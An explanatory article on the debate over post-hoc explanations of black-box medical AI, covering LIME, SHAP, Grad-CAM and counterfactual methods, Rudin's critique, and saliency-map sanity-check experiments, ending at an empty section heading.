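# The case against post-hoc explanations of black-box medical AI, and the replies to it

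## Black-box medical AI and what explanations were meant to achieve

A post-hoc explanation is an account of an AI system's output that a separate procedure produces after the system has been trained. A familiar medical example is a program that reports pneumonia from a chest X-ray and overlays a heat map marking the parts of the lung that most influenced the result. Doctors were thought to need such explanations because the program itself is too complex for anyone to follow. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) and *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argued that these explanations are unlikely to deliver what their promoters expected. The most direct reply is *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026).

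In *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) presented a neural network, which is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts until the outputs fit known examples. The network, also called CheXNet, takes a frontal chest X-ray and returns a probability of pneumonia and a heat map. The researchers used a public collection of 112,120 images from 30,805 patients. They held back 420 images, had four radiologists read them, and compared the radiologists with the network on the F1 score, which combines the share of pneumonia diagnoses that are correct with the share of pneumonia cases detected. The network scored 0.435, above the radiologists' average of 0.387, but nobody could explain how it did better.

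Hospitals now use similar commercial products. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* describes one, Lunit INSIGHT CXR, which checks for ten findings, including consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other matter, as in pneumonia). It returns a heat map along with a score from 0 to 100 for each finding. It too runs on a deep neural network, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Based Automated Detection of Chest X-ray Abnormalities*. The University of Tokyo Hospital has used a Fujifilm product, CXR-AID, since April 2023. That software covers nodules, consolidation and collapsed lung, but *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* notes that its heat map does not indicate which of them it has found. A doctor who sees a red patch therefore has to work out which finding it marks.

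### Opaque models, readable models and explanations added afterwards

CheXNet has 121 layers of calculation. *An Empirical Study on Detecting COVID-19 in Chest X-ray Images* (2020) counts about 7.1 million parameters in a network of the same design that researchers adapted to detect COVID-19. A hospital could inspect every parameter and still not understand how the network reaches its output, because a single parameter does not stand for a shadow in the left lung or an enlarged heart, and the output depends on how many parameters combine. Babic and colleagues define a black box in this sense as a model whose function from inputs to outputs people cannot understand at an ordinary human level, either because it has too many parameters or because it combines and transforms them in complicated ways.

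Hatherley and colleagues borrow a finer distinction from the philosopher Anders Søgaard. A model has training opacity when experts cannot tell how the training data produced its parameters, which can depend even on the order of the examples. It has inference opacity when experts cannot tell, by inspecting the model, why it gives a particular output for a particular input. Inference opacity is the main concern for a doctor treating a patient, and post-hoc explanations are supposed to reduce it.

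Developers can also avoid the problem from the start by choosing an interpretable model, one simple enough that people can see how it reaches its output. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. A decision tree applies a series of tests, each depending on the result of the last, until it reaches an output. Neither is transparent to everyone (Babic and colleagues grant that even a regression takes some background to read), but with reasonable effort a person can follow the actual calculation that produced the output.

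Interpretable models are sometimes as accurate as any other. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, cite a stroke prediction model that matched the most accurate machine-learning methods and was as easy to read as the scoring rules doctors already use. Interpretability is harder to achieve with images. CheXNet, for example, works from X-ray images of 224 by 224 pixels, and none of these roughly 50,000 pixels has medical meaning on its own. Babic and colleagues expect that a ban on complex models would reduce accuracy for this sort of data and for genetic sequences. They report that many of the AI devices the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed onto the market by 2021 were black boxes. In practice, requiring explanations for such devices means requiring post-hoc ones.

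With a post-hoc explanation, the black box still produces the answers, and the explanation is produced separately, often by a surrogate model, which is a simple model fitted to the black box's outputs. CheXNet's heat map instead comes from a further calculation on values inside the network. An interpretable model's explanation is the calculation that produces its answer, whereas a post-hoc explanation may match the black box's calculation closely or hardly at all. The closeness of this match is called fidelity.

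Researchers in this field use terms differently, which has caused some needless argument. Babic and colleagues reserve "explainable AI" for black boxes with post-hoc explanations attached and contrast it with interpretable AI. Cinà and colleagues use "explainable AI" as an umbrella term that includes interpretable models. *Ethical, legal, and social issues of AI use in emergency healthcare*, a review of the literature on emergency medicine, found that the papers it covered did not clearly distinguish the terms. Defending "explainable AI" by praising a decision tree therefore does not answer the critics, because they do not object to decision trees.

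Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one output, such as why a model gave a particular X-ray a high probability of pneumonia. The heat map is local, and so is a feature attribution that lists how much each of a patient's laboratory values contributed to a risk score. A global explanation concerns the model's behaviour as a whole. A partial dependence plot, for example, is a graph of how a model's predictions vary with one input, such as age, across all the patients in a dataset. Knowledge of one kind does not automatically carry over to the other, because a laboratory value may matter a great deal to a model in general but play no part in its prediction for a particular patient.

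### Three promises and the steps between them

Explanation methods were expected to help doctors almost from the start. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, one of the most widely used techniques, and illustrated it with a model that predicts a patient has the flu. LIME shows which symptoms led to the prediction. Sneezing and headache counted for flu, and the absence of fatigue counted against it. The doctor can then use their own knowledge of flu to decide whether to trust the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguished trusting a single prediction from trusting a model enough to put it into use, and proposed to solve the second problem by showing people a well-chosen set of explained predictions. In one dataset they described, patients' identification numbers happened to correlate strongly with the diagnosis. A model that relied on these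 numbers would perform very well in testing but fail in the clinic, and an explanation that listed "patient ID" among the reasons would make the problem obvious.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, pursued the same idea on a larger scale. Its *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* programme, whose teams showed their first prototypes in 2018, sought techniques that would let users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. In a presentation to industry, DARPA listed what a user should be able to say, including "I know when you fail" and "I know when to trust you". It also listed the ability to correct the system's mistakes, but marked this aim "perhaps".

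Writers on medicine adopted these hopes and added to them. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* lists reasons ranging from bias detection to informed consent and legal liability. Hatherley and colleagues reduce the central ones to three: explanations were meant to improve users' understanding of black-box systems, promote appropriate reliance on them, and lower the risk to patients.

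Appropriate reliance means following a model's advice when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Only this kind of reliance could be expected to make patients safer, but much of the early literature refers simply to trust. Ribeiro and colleagues began from the worry that people will not use a model they do not trust, which is also an obvious concern for manufacturers. But the researchers also wanted people to spot the predictions that should not be trusted. These aims are different, because an explanation that made doctors more willing to accept whatever the model advised would serve the first and defeat the second.

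For an explanation to make care safer at the bedside, four things have to happen in turn. In the pneumonia case they are these:

1. The explanation matches the model. The area in red really did push the probability of pneumonia up.
2. The clinician learns something true from it, for example that the network responded to consolidated lung and not to a chest tube lying across the same spot.
3. The clinician then judges the advice better. She accepts more of the correct reports and overrules more of the mistaken ones.
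4. Patients come to harm less often, because her better judgements change who receives which treatment.

Success at one step does not guarantee success at the next. A heat map can be perfectly faithful to the model and still mislead, because it shows only which part of the image mattered, and viewers have to infer why. For a patient with pneumonia in two parts of the lungs, one of the radiologists who captioned the CheXNet images wrote that the model correctly detects the diseased areas "to arrive at the pneumonia diagnosis". That may be true, but the radiologist could not have learned it from the colours alone. A doctor may also understand a model well and still defer to it out of haste. Even better judgement will do little for patients if their treatment would have been the same either way.

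Research has concentrated on the beginning of this chain. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a 2026 review of models for sepsis in intensive care, found 64 studies that reported some form of explanation, mostly post-hoc. The explanations often highlighted medically plausible inputs, such as age, lactate and organ failure. But most described the model in general and did not help with a particular patient, and few studies showed how an explanation would change what clinicians did or how patients fared.

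As the patient-ID example illustrates, developers and hospitals might also use explanations to discover a faulty model before any doctor relies on it. Many people also expected explanations to help with accountability by letting investigators retrace what went wrong after an error and determine who was responsible.

### The critics of 2021 and the reply of 2026

In July 2021, Boris Babic, Sara Gerke, Theodoros Evgeniou and Glenn Cohen published an article in *Science* on explainable medical AI. Babic works in philosophy and statistics, Gerke and Cohen in law, and Evgeniou at the business school INSEAD. They opposed what they saw as a near-consensus among academics, governments and civil society groups that medical AI ought to be explainable, at a time when lawmakers were moving towards making it compulsory. They argued that this consensus "overstates the benefits and undercounts the drawbacks".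 In their view, post-hoc explanations are unlikely to produce understanding, trust or accountability, and tend instead to create "ersatz understanding", a false impression that one understands the model. They also argued that these explanations can mislead their users, and that requiring a good explanation for every model would keep some of the more accurate models off the market.

Babic and colleagues call explainability "fool's gold", but the phrase is better known than their qualifications. They do not object to interpretable models, and for some decisions they would use only those. If a hospital used predictions of kidney damage to allocate a small number of dialysis machines, they would give up some accuracy for rules that everybody could inspect beforehand. They also accept that researchers may fit approximations to a black box to find hypotheses worth testing or to improve the system.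 They do not object to black boxes in themselves, and they think accuracy matters more than understanding for a program that detects irregular heart rhythms. They mainly oppose regulators making explanations a condition of selling a device, because evidence from clinical trials would bear more directly on safety.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam followed in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2021. Marzyeh Ghassemi works in computer science and medical engineering at MIT, Luke Oakden-Rayner at the Australian Institute for Machine Learning, and Andrew Beam in epidemiology and biomedical informatics at Harvard. They call it a false hope that explanations will win health workers' trust, make the AI's decision process transparent and reduce bias. They hold that current methods are unlikely to achieve these goals "for patient-level decision support", when a doctor is deciding about one person.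 Like Babic and colleagues, they warn against making explainability a requirement. According to Cinà and colleagues, Ghassemi and colleagues allow that explanations can be useful in the general case. Neither group of critics condemns using post-hoc methods to study a model's overall behaviour, as a data team might do to find oddities to investigate.

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review, sorted 34 publications by their position on whether explainability is necessary in clinical AI. It found no consensus and no trend towards one over the six years it covered.

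Hatherley and colleagues published their defence in February 2026 in the *Hastings Center Report*, a bioethics journal. They accept the premise the critics rely on most, that post-hoc explanations approximate a black box's workings rather than reproduce them, but deny that this makes the explanations useless. They argue that an approximate explanation can still give a doctor functional understanding, meaning the ability to predict how the output will change when the input changes. They also argue that it can make doctors working with AI more accurate and help them justify their decisions.

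Second, they reject what they call the "silver bullet" thesis, the assumption that there is one black-box problem with a single solution. They distinguish three technical problems, following a survey by Riccardo Guidotti and colleagues: the lack of an account of a model's overall logic, the lack of an account of a single output, and the difficulty of checking a particular property, such as which input features matter. Building transparent models that perform as well as opaque ones is a separate task. They also take three ethical questions from the philosopher Maya Krishnan: whether a clinician is justified in accepting a recommendation she cannot understand, how anyone can notice that a model discriminates or relies on irrelevant features, and what a doctor should do when she disagrees with the model's recommendation. Some of these ethical questions may be answerable without explaining how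 the model works. For example, data on how reliable a system has been can help justify accepting its recommendations.

If that is right, it makes little sense to ask whether post-hoc explanations solve the black-box problem. A heat map might help a radiologist weigh one doubtful scan but be useless for discovering that a model misses pneumonia more often in women. The two sides would also contradict each other less than their papers' titles suggest. Hatherley and colleagues maintain that explanations can help under some conditions, which is compatible with their being unlikely to help in ordinary cases, and neither claim settles whether the law should require them. Cinà and colleagues review seven criticisms of explainable AI and find none of them a decisive reason to abandon the search for better methods, but they allow that the techniques may not yet be mature enough for guidelines to make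 them a hard requirement.

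## How post-hoc explanations are computed and why they only approximate the model

Clinicians usually see an explanation as a short bar chart, a coloured patch on an image or a sentence. Four widely discussed methods for producing these are LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM and counterfactual explanations. LIME and SHAP run the black-box model many times on altered versions of the patient's data. Grad-CAM uses values from inside a neural network. A counterfactual explanation describes changes to the patient's data that would have led the model to give a different answer.

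### LIME: a simple model fitted around one patient

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It needs the patient's data, the ability to run the model on new data, and a description of the patient as a list of ones and zeros. For suspected flu, each entry might stand for a symptom. For an image, it stands for a patch of similar neighbouring pixels. The program then works in four steps:

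1. It makes thousands of variants of the patient by switching off entries at random, so that a symptom disappears or a patch turns grey.
2. It runs the black box on every variant and records the output.
3. It gives each variant a weight, large if the variant closely resembles the patient and small if it does not.
4. It fits a linear model to the recorded outputs, using only a few entries and letting the heavily weighted variants count most.

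In symbols, Ribeiro and colleagues choose the explanation

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\ \sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the black box, $g$ a candidate simple model, $x$ the patient, $z$ a variant and $z'$ its list of ones and zeros. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as the variant moves away from the patient. The sum measures how badly $g$ disagrees with $f$ near the patient, and $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity. In practice the penalty is a cap on the number of entries, ten for instance. The clinician sees those entries as bars, with one colour for evidence in favour of the prediction and another for evidence against it.

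The formula gives up some fidelity to stay short, and Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two ways it can fail. The entries available to it may be unable to express the model's reason. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", for example, no selection of patches can explain why, because every patch is sepia. The model may also curve so sharply near the patient that no straight line fits it. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that the random sampling introduces uncertainty, so a second run may produce different weights.

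Someone also has to choose how large a region around the input the approximation should cover. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, fitted straight lines to a curve with a single input, using regions of different widths around the same point. The line sloped up or down depending on the width. They compare this to a driver asking which way is north. Pointing is good enough for a short trip, but over a longer one the road may double back. When they used the line from the narrowest region to find an input that would bring the score down to -10, the true score at that input was 91.5.

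### SHAP: dividing a prediction among its inputs

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players according to what each one adds. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) applied them to machine learning under the name SHAP, treating the inputs as players and the prediction as the winnings.

The program needs the patient's values, the model and a reference to measure from, usually a set of other patients. It starts with the average prediction for the reference patients, as if it knew nothing about this one. It then reveals the patient's values one at a time and notes how far each moves the prediction. The size of a move can depend on what the program has already revealed, so the Shapley value averages over every possible order:

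$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the set of all $M$ inputs, and $v(S)$ is the prediction when only the values of the inputs in $S$ are known. The term in square brackets is the change in the prediction when the value of input $i$ is also known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$.

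Most models cannot run with values missing, so the program fills the gaps with values from reference patients and averages the results. Strictly, it should use only reference patients who resemble this one in the values already revealed. A common shortcut treats the inputs as independent and uses any reference patient, which can create unrealistic combinations, such as a frail ninety-year-old with a young athlete's heart rate. Cinà and colleagues relay the advice to keep such cases out of the calculation, partly because an adversary can exploit them to make SHAP misleading.

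The number of sets doubles with every extra input, so most versions of SHAP approximate the sum. Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's fitting procedure gives Shapley values if it uses a particular set of weights in place of its usual ones. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) presents an exact method for models built from decision trees. It explains a prediction from a model with 1,000 trees and 100 inputs in 0.08 seconds.

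The clinician typically sees a chart that starts at the average risk and moves up or down with each of the patient's values until it reaches the patient's predicted risk. The contributions always add up exactly to the difference between the two. Lundberg and Lee showed that only Shapley values combine this property with two others: a missing input gets no credit, and an input never loses credit when the model changes to depend on it more. These properties concern how to divide credit fairly. They don't guarantee that the contributions show how the prediction would change if one value were different, which a clinician is more likely to ask.

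### Two different models with the same chart

Two hypothetical models predict a patient's risk from age and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen.

| Patient | Combination model | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Normal lactate, 75 or younger | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| High lactate only | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Over 75 only | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| High lactate and over 75 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

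The patient has high lactate and is over 75, and the reference patient has neither. In the combination model, lactate adds nothing if the program reveals it first (0.10 − 0.10) and 0.60 if it comes after age (0.70 − 0.10). The average is 0.30, and the same calculation for age gives 0.30. In the additive model, each input adds 0.30 in either order. Both models therefore produce the same chart, which starts at 0.10, adds 0.30 for lactate and 0.30 for age, and ends at 0.70.

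Suppose the clinician doubts the lactate result because the blood sample stood too long before testing. To find the risk with normal lactate, she subtracts 0.30 from 0.70 and gets 0.40. That is correct for the additive model, but the combination model would give 0.10, and she can't tell from the chart which model she has.

The chart's arithmetic is correct. The value of 0.30 is an average over two orders, but her patient is still over 75, and for such a patient the combination model's risk falls by 0.60 when lactate becomes normal. Changing the reference would not make the subtraction work. If the four kinds of patient were equally common and SHAP started from their average, the combination model would start at 0.25 and lactate would get 0.225, so her subtraction would give 0.475. The subtraction would then fail even for the additive model. Lactate would get 0.15, so she would calculate a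 risk of 0.55 when the model gives 0.40, because the chart would measure from average lactate rather than normal lactate.

Lundberg and colleagues argued for SHAP using an example almost identical to the combination model. They told 34 people recruited online that a person's risk of a disease had risen from 20 to 80 because of a fever together with a cough, and asked them to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split, which is also what SHAP gives. The experiment supports SHAP as a way of dividing credit, but the researchers did not ask participants what the risk would be without the cough.

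The same researchers also devised a remedy, SHAP interaction values, which separate each input's own effect from the interaction between two inputs. For two inputs measured from the reference patient, the total interaction is the prediction with both, minus the predictions with each alone, plus the prediction with neither. The total is 0.60 for the combination model and zero for the additive one, so a chart that displayed it would distinguish the two models.

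Real models have many more inputs, and a full list of interactions quickly becomes unreadable. In a medical example from *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations* (2024), the complete breakdown had 2,516 coefficients and took 30 minutes to compute. Ordinary SHAP took under a second, but the high value it gave to the patient's age of 55 combined the effect of age itself and its interaction with diabetes and hypertension. The paper's compromise is to group inputs that interact and give each group a single value.

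Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that attributions can fail to show how a model responds to an input. Their theorem covers any method whose contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the reference prediction, and which, when a model is a plain sum of separate effects, calculates each input's contribution from that input's effect alone. SHAP meets both conditions. If the class of models is flexible enough to include ordinary neural networks and the inputs vary continuously, there are always two models that give an input the same attribution but respond in opposite ways when that input changes. Someone who has only the attribution, and no further knowledge of the model, therefore cannot be sure of doing better than guessing whether raising the input raises the prediction. Even an attribution of zero does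 not show that the model ignores the input.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and results in practice could be better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained neural networks on real datasets, and found that SHAP was also close to guessing there, both on the direction of an effect and on whether the model was sensitive to an input. LIME and other local methods could do better on simple tables of data. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a simpler approach: changing the input and running the model again. Babic and colleagues likewise suggest letting users request outputs for varied inputs, as an alternative to explanations. In the lactate example, one extra run gives the clinician the right answer for either model.

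### Grad-CAM: a heat map from inside the network

Grad-CAM applies to convolutional neural networks, such as CheXNet. These networks pass small filters over an image, layer after layer. In the last of these layers, each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers recording how strongly the filter responded at each place. The rest of the network turns these grids into a score for each finding.

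Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, start from the image, the finding to explain and the network's internal values. They first calculate gradients: how much the score for pneumonia, say, would change if each number in a feature map rose slightly. They average the gradients across each map to get one weight per map. Finally they add up the maps, multiplied by their weights, and set negative results to zero:

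$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L=\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Bigr)$$

$A^k$ is the $k$-th feature map, $Z$ is the number of cells in it, $y$ is the score, and $L$ is the finished heat map. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero.

The clinician sees the result as colours laid over the X-ray. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, the grid had 14 by 14 cells, and software stretched it to the size of the image. On an X-ray 224 pixels wide, each cell covers a block 16 pixels across. The stretching produces the smooth outline of a red patch, so the outline does not mean that the network traced the edge of a lesion. The final step also removes any region that counted against pneumonia, so the viewer cannot tell it from a region that had no effect.

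Because Grad-CAM averages the gradients across each feature map, it can colour places the network did not use. Suppose a filter responds equally to both lungs, but the rest of the network uses only its response on the left. The gradient is 1 on the left and 0 on the right, the average is 0.5, and Grad-CAM colours both lungs alike. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) proposes multiplying each cell by its own gradient instead. The paper proves that for networks whose feature maps feed a single final layer, the resulting map shows the locations the network used, and that Grad-CAM's map is not guaranteed to. This flaw does not affect CheXNet, which averages each feature map before computing its score, so the gradient is already the same in every cell. Even in CheXNet, a cell marks only roughly where the information came from, because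 its value depends on a wider area of the X-ray.

### Counterfactual explanations: the nearest patient with a different result

A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have changed the output. Wachter and colleagues proposed the idea for people facing automated decisions, such as a refused loan. The program needs the person's data, the model and a target output $y'$, and searches for the closest altered person $x'$ who gets it:

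$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

The first term pulls the output towards the target, and the program raises $\lambda$ until the output is close enough. The second term, $d$, keeps the altered person similar to the real one. Wachter and colleagues calculate it by adding up the changes in all the inputs, each divided by how much that input typically varies. This favours changing only a few inputs.

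"Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box" tests its method on a neural network that predicts diabetes risk from eight inputs, including age, body mass index and number of pregnancies. For each woman, the method looks for changes to the inputs that would bring her score to about 0.5 and reports them in a sentence. One woman would have scored 0.51 if her insulin level two hours into a glucose tolerance test had been 154.3. Another would have needed both a different glucose level and a different insulin level.

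Anyone with access to the model can easily check a counterfactual explanation of this kind by entering the altered values. But the explanation describes the model, not the patient's body, so a treatment that moved her insulin to 154.3 might not lower her risk of diabetes. The search can also return impossible values. In an example about law students, a poor choice of distance measure produced a grade average of -1.6. With images, the smallest change that flips the result is often invisible to people, and Wachter and colleagues do not consider the method reliable for images without further research.

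One counterfactual also leaves most of the model undescribed. For the patient over 75 with high lactate, the statement "with normal lactate, the risk would have been 0.10" is true of the combination model. It could also be true of a model that used lactate alone and ignored age. Wachter and colleagues likewise note that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race had no influence. They recommend giving several different counterfactuals.

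### Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that no post-hoc explanation can be completely faithful to a black box, and that people should use interpretable models instead. If an explanation were completely faithful to what the model computes, it would be equal to the model. People could then use the explanation instead of the model, and the model would never have been a black box. Any explanation of a true black box must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and a user who cannot tell which cases those are cannot trust the explanation or the black box.

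Babic and colleagues also use the premise, and Ribeiro and colleagues had already conceded in 2016 that an explanation usually cannot be completely faithful without being a full description of the model. Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model that is supposed to replicate most of the first one's behaviour. Given that meaning, the conclusion follows, because the two models either agree about every possible patient or disagree about some.

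But an explanation can describe one property of a model without reproducing the whole model. "With normal lactate, this patient's risk would have been 0.10" is true of the combination model, though it omits nearly everything else about it. Similarly, a discharge summary isn't considered false because it leaves out most of what happened on the ward. Rudin's argument shows that every readable explanation of a black box must be incomplete, but whether an explanation is also false depends on what it asserts, or on what its reader takes it to assert.

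A Shapley value of 0.30 for lactate is its share of the credit for a prediction, and reading it as a forecast of what happens when lactate becomes normal is a mistake. LIME's weights accurately describe the line that best fits the sampled variants, but predictions from that line are wrong wherever the black box departs from it. A counterfactual is true if the model gives the stated output for the changed input, but it may not list everything that mattered.

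Rudin also gives an example of a plainly false explanation. Models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again often use age and criminal history but not race. Both inputs correlate with race in the data Rudin describes, so a surrogate could imitate such a model's predictions quite well with a rule that someone will be arrested "because they are black", even though the model doesn't use race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts, when it fitted a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

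SHAP can make a similar mistake in its strict form. Suppose a model uses lactate but not blood pressure, and the two are correlated in very sick patients. Knowing the blood pressure then changes the expected lactate, so SHAP gives blood pressure some credit. The independence shortcut avoids this error but introduces the unrealistic patients described above.

Rudin also objects that saliency maps leave out how the network uses the areas they mark. In one example, a picture's map for "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as its map for "flute". This is a strong objection to the maps' incompleteness, but it does not make either map false. Rudin suggests calling such outputs "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations, which largely concedes the point, since a summary can be accurate.

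Hatherley and colleagues give a different answer, quoting the philosopher Andrés Páez, who points out that scientists learn from models and idealisations that are literally false. This concedes more than the defence needs to. The comparison is also not entirely reassuring, because a physicist who ignores air resistance knows that the result will fail for a feather, while a clinician looking at a LIME chart usually doesn't know where its straight-line approximation stops fitting the model.

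### Why the match is more than chance

LIME fits its surrogate to match the black box's outputs on thousands of variants of the input. SHAP's numbers are averages of the model's outputs, Grad-CAM uses the network's gradients, and a counterfactual search tests its candidates on the model. So Hatherley and colleagues put it too strongly when, in setting out the critics' case, they write that any correspondence between a post-hoc explanation and the black box's reasoning is "merely a matter of chance".

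Ribeiro and colleagues also tested how closely LIME's explanations matched the models they explained. They trained simple models to classify book and DVD reviews as positive or negative, so that they could see which words the models relied on, at most ten for any review. LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of those words on average, far more than a random choice would. The result may not hold for a deep network that classifies X-rays, and some saliency methods have produced plausible maps even for untrained networks. The critics are right that nothing guarantees a match between an explanation and the model's internal steps, but the lack of a guarantee does not make a match accidental.

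The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues is compatible with this. Shapley values depend systematically on the model, but they do not contain enough information to determine how the model responds to a particular change, just as you cannot work out two numbers from their sum alone.

### When an error matters for the patient at hand

Rudin's 90% is an average over many patients, so it does not measure how closely the surrogate matches the model for a particular patient. The surrogate's mistakes may cluster among people with rare combinations of diseases, in which case its accuracy would be well below 90% for them and well above 90% for ordinary patients. Software can easily compare the two predictions for each patient and withhold the explanation or display a warning when they differ widely, such as when the black box predicts 0.70 and the surrogate predicts 0.45. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested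 estimating how well LIME's line fits around each case and showing users the result, and Cinà and colleagues mention similar work on the uncertainty of Shapley values. A good fit still does not prove that the surrogate uses the same inputs as the model, as the example about race shows.

Whether an error matters also depends on what the clinician wants to know and what she will decide. Suppose the hospital treats any patient whose risk exceeds 0.30. The clinician who doubts the lactate result reads 0.40 off the chart and treats the patient, although the combination model would have given a risk of 0.10 with normal lactate. With a threshold of 0.05, she would treat the patient at either risk, so the error wouldn't affect her decision. If she only wants to know whether lactate played any part in the prediction, the chart is correct for both models.

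This kind of checking is easiest with health records, where, as Cinà and colleagues point out, an input such as glucose or body mass index has a clear meaning. A clinician can replace a doubtful laboratory value and run the model again, but she cannot do the same with the pixels of a chest X-ray. She could cover the suspicious area with a grey patch, as LIME does, but the resulting image would be unlike any in the network's training data, and the score might drop because of the patch rather than the missing consolidation.

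## Experiments on whether explanations track the model

Babic and colleagues also object that post-hoc explanations may lack robustness. A robust method ordinarily gives similar explanations for similar inputs. They warn that changing a few pixels might produce a very different, perhaps competing, explanation, and that even experts might be unable to account for the difference. For example, a doctor would have good reason to doubt a device that diagnosed pneumonia from two nearly identical X-rays of one patient but marked the left lung in red on one and the right lung on the other.

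Babic and colleagues write only that this might happen and cite no experiment, but other researchers had already made it happen. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) mentions two earlier papers in which researchers deliberately manipulated saliency maps. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) cites two more, in which invisibly small changes to an image altered its map. These researchers searched for harmful changes, so their results prove that the weakness exists, but not that a slightly different exposure or a deeper breath would often trigger it.

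Robustness is also different from fidelity. If a small change in the input sharply changes the black box's output, a faithful explanation has to change too. The combination model from the previous section predicts a risk of 0.70 for patients over 75 with high lactate and 0.10 for everyone else. For an 80-year-old whose lactate is just below the cut-off, the SHAP chart shows no contributions. For an 80-year-old just above it, the chart shows 0.30 for each input. Both charts are correct. Bilodeau and colleagues describe a related proof by other researchers that smoothly varying attributions can fail near a model's decision boundary, where the right advice about which way to change an input suddenly flips. The robustness argument is therefore strongest when the explanation changes and the model's output does not.

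### Randomising the network

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They found that the maps from some saliency methods looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines sharp changes in brightness without using a neural network.

In their first test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers and compared the maps before and after. In a network trained on everyday photographs, they randomised 17 blocks of layers in turn, starting at the output. In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks could only guess on new images. A map that explains what a network has learned should look different after either treatment. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly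 reassigned diagnoses gave the same explanation as one trained on the original diagnoses, that explanation could not have been explaining how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

Grad-CAM passed both tests, as did the plain gradient, which measures how much a small change in each pixel would alter the score. Guided Backpropagation, which works like the plain gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed however many layers were randomised. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, gave a mixed result. After several blocks had been randomised, the outline of a bird was still visible, but the pixels counting for and against the prediction had changed so much that the signed correlation with the original map was close to zero. Someone judging by eye would have missed this change.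 *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the first test and found that every method that left the gradients unmodified was sensitive to it.

Later work cast doubt on the test. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued that a method can fail the test because of the task. When an image shows one handwritten digit on a blank background, the digit is the only thing to highlight, so the maps for a trained and an untrained network may correctly look similar. They designed tasks without this problem. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the photograph that determined the label when the network was trained, and both photographs when it was not.

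A method can also pass a randomisation check without explaining anything. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that random noise gets an excellent score, because two unrelated noise patterns are never similar. They also noted that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, it can't affect the network's output before or after randomisation, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. When Binder and colleagues instead blurred image regions in the order of importance each method gave them and measured the effect on the network's output, Guided Backpropagation did better than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients.

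The test can still expose a method whose maps would be the same for any network on any task. But it cannot rank the methods that pass, and passing means little. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) tested Grad-CAM on two chest X-ray models, and it passed again. One model was a convolutional network of the same design as CheXNet, and the other was a vision transformer, a newer design that divides the image into squares and calculates how much each should draw on the others. Randomising the final layer reduced the average correlation with the original maps to 0.03 for the convolutional network and −0.13 for the transformer. The study also found many other problems with the maps.

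### Heat maps compared with radiologists' outlines

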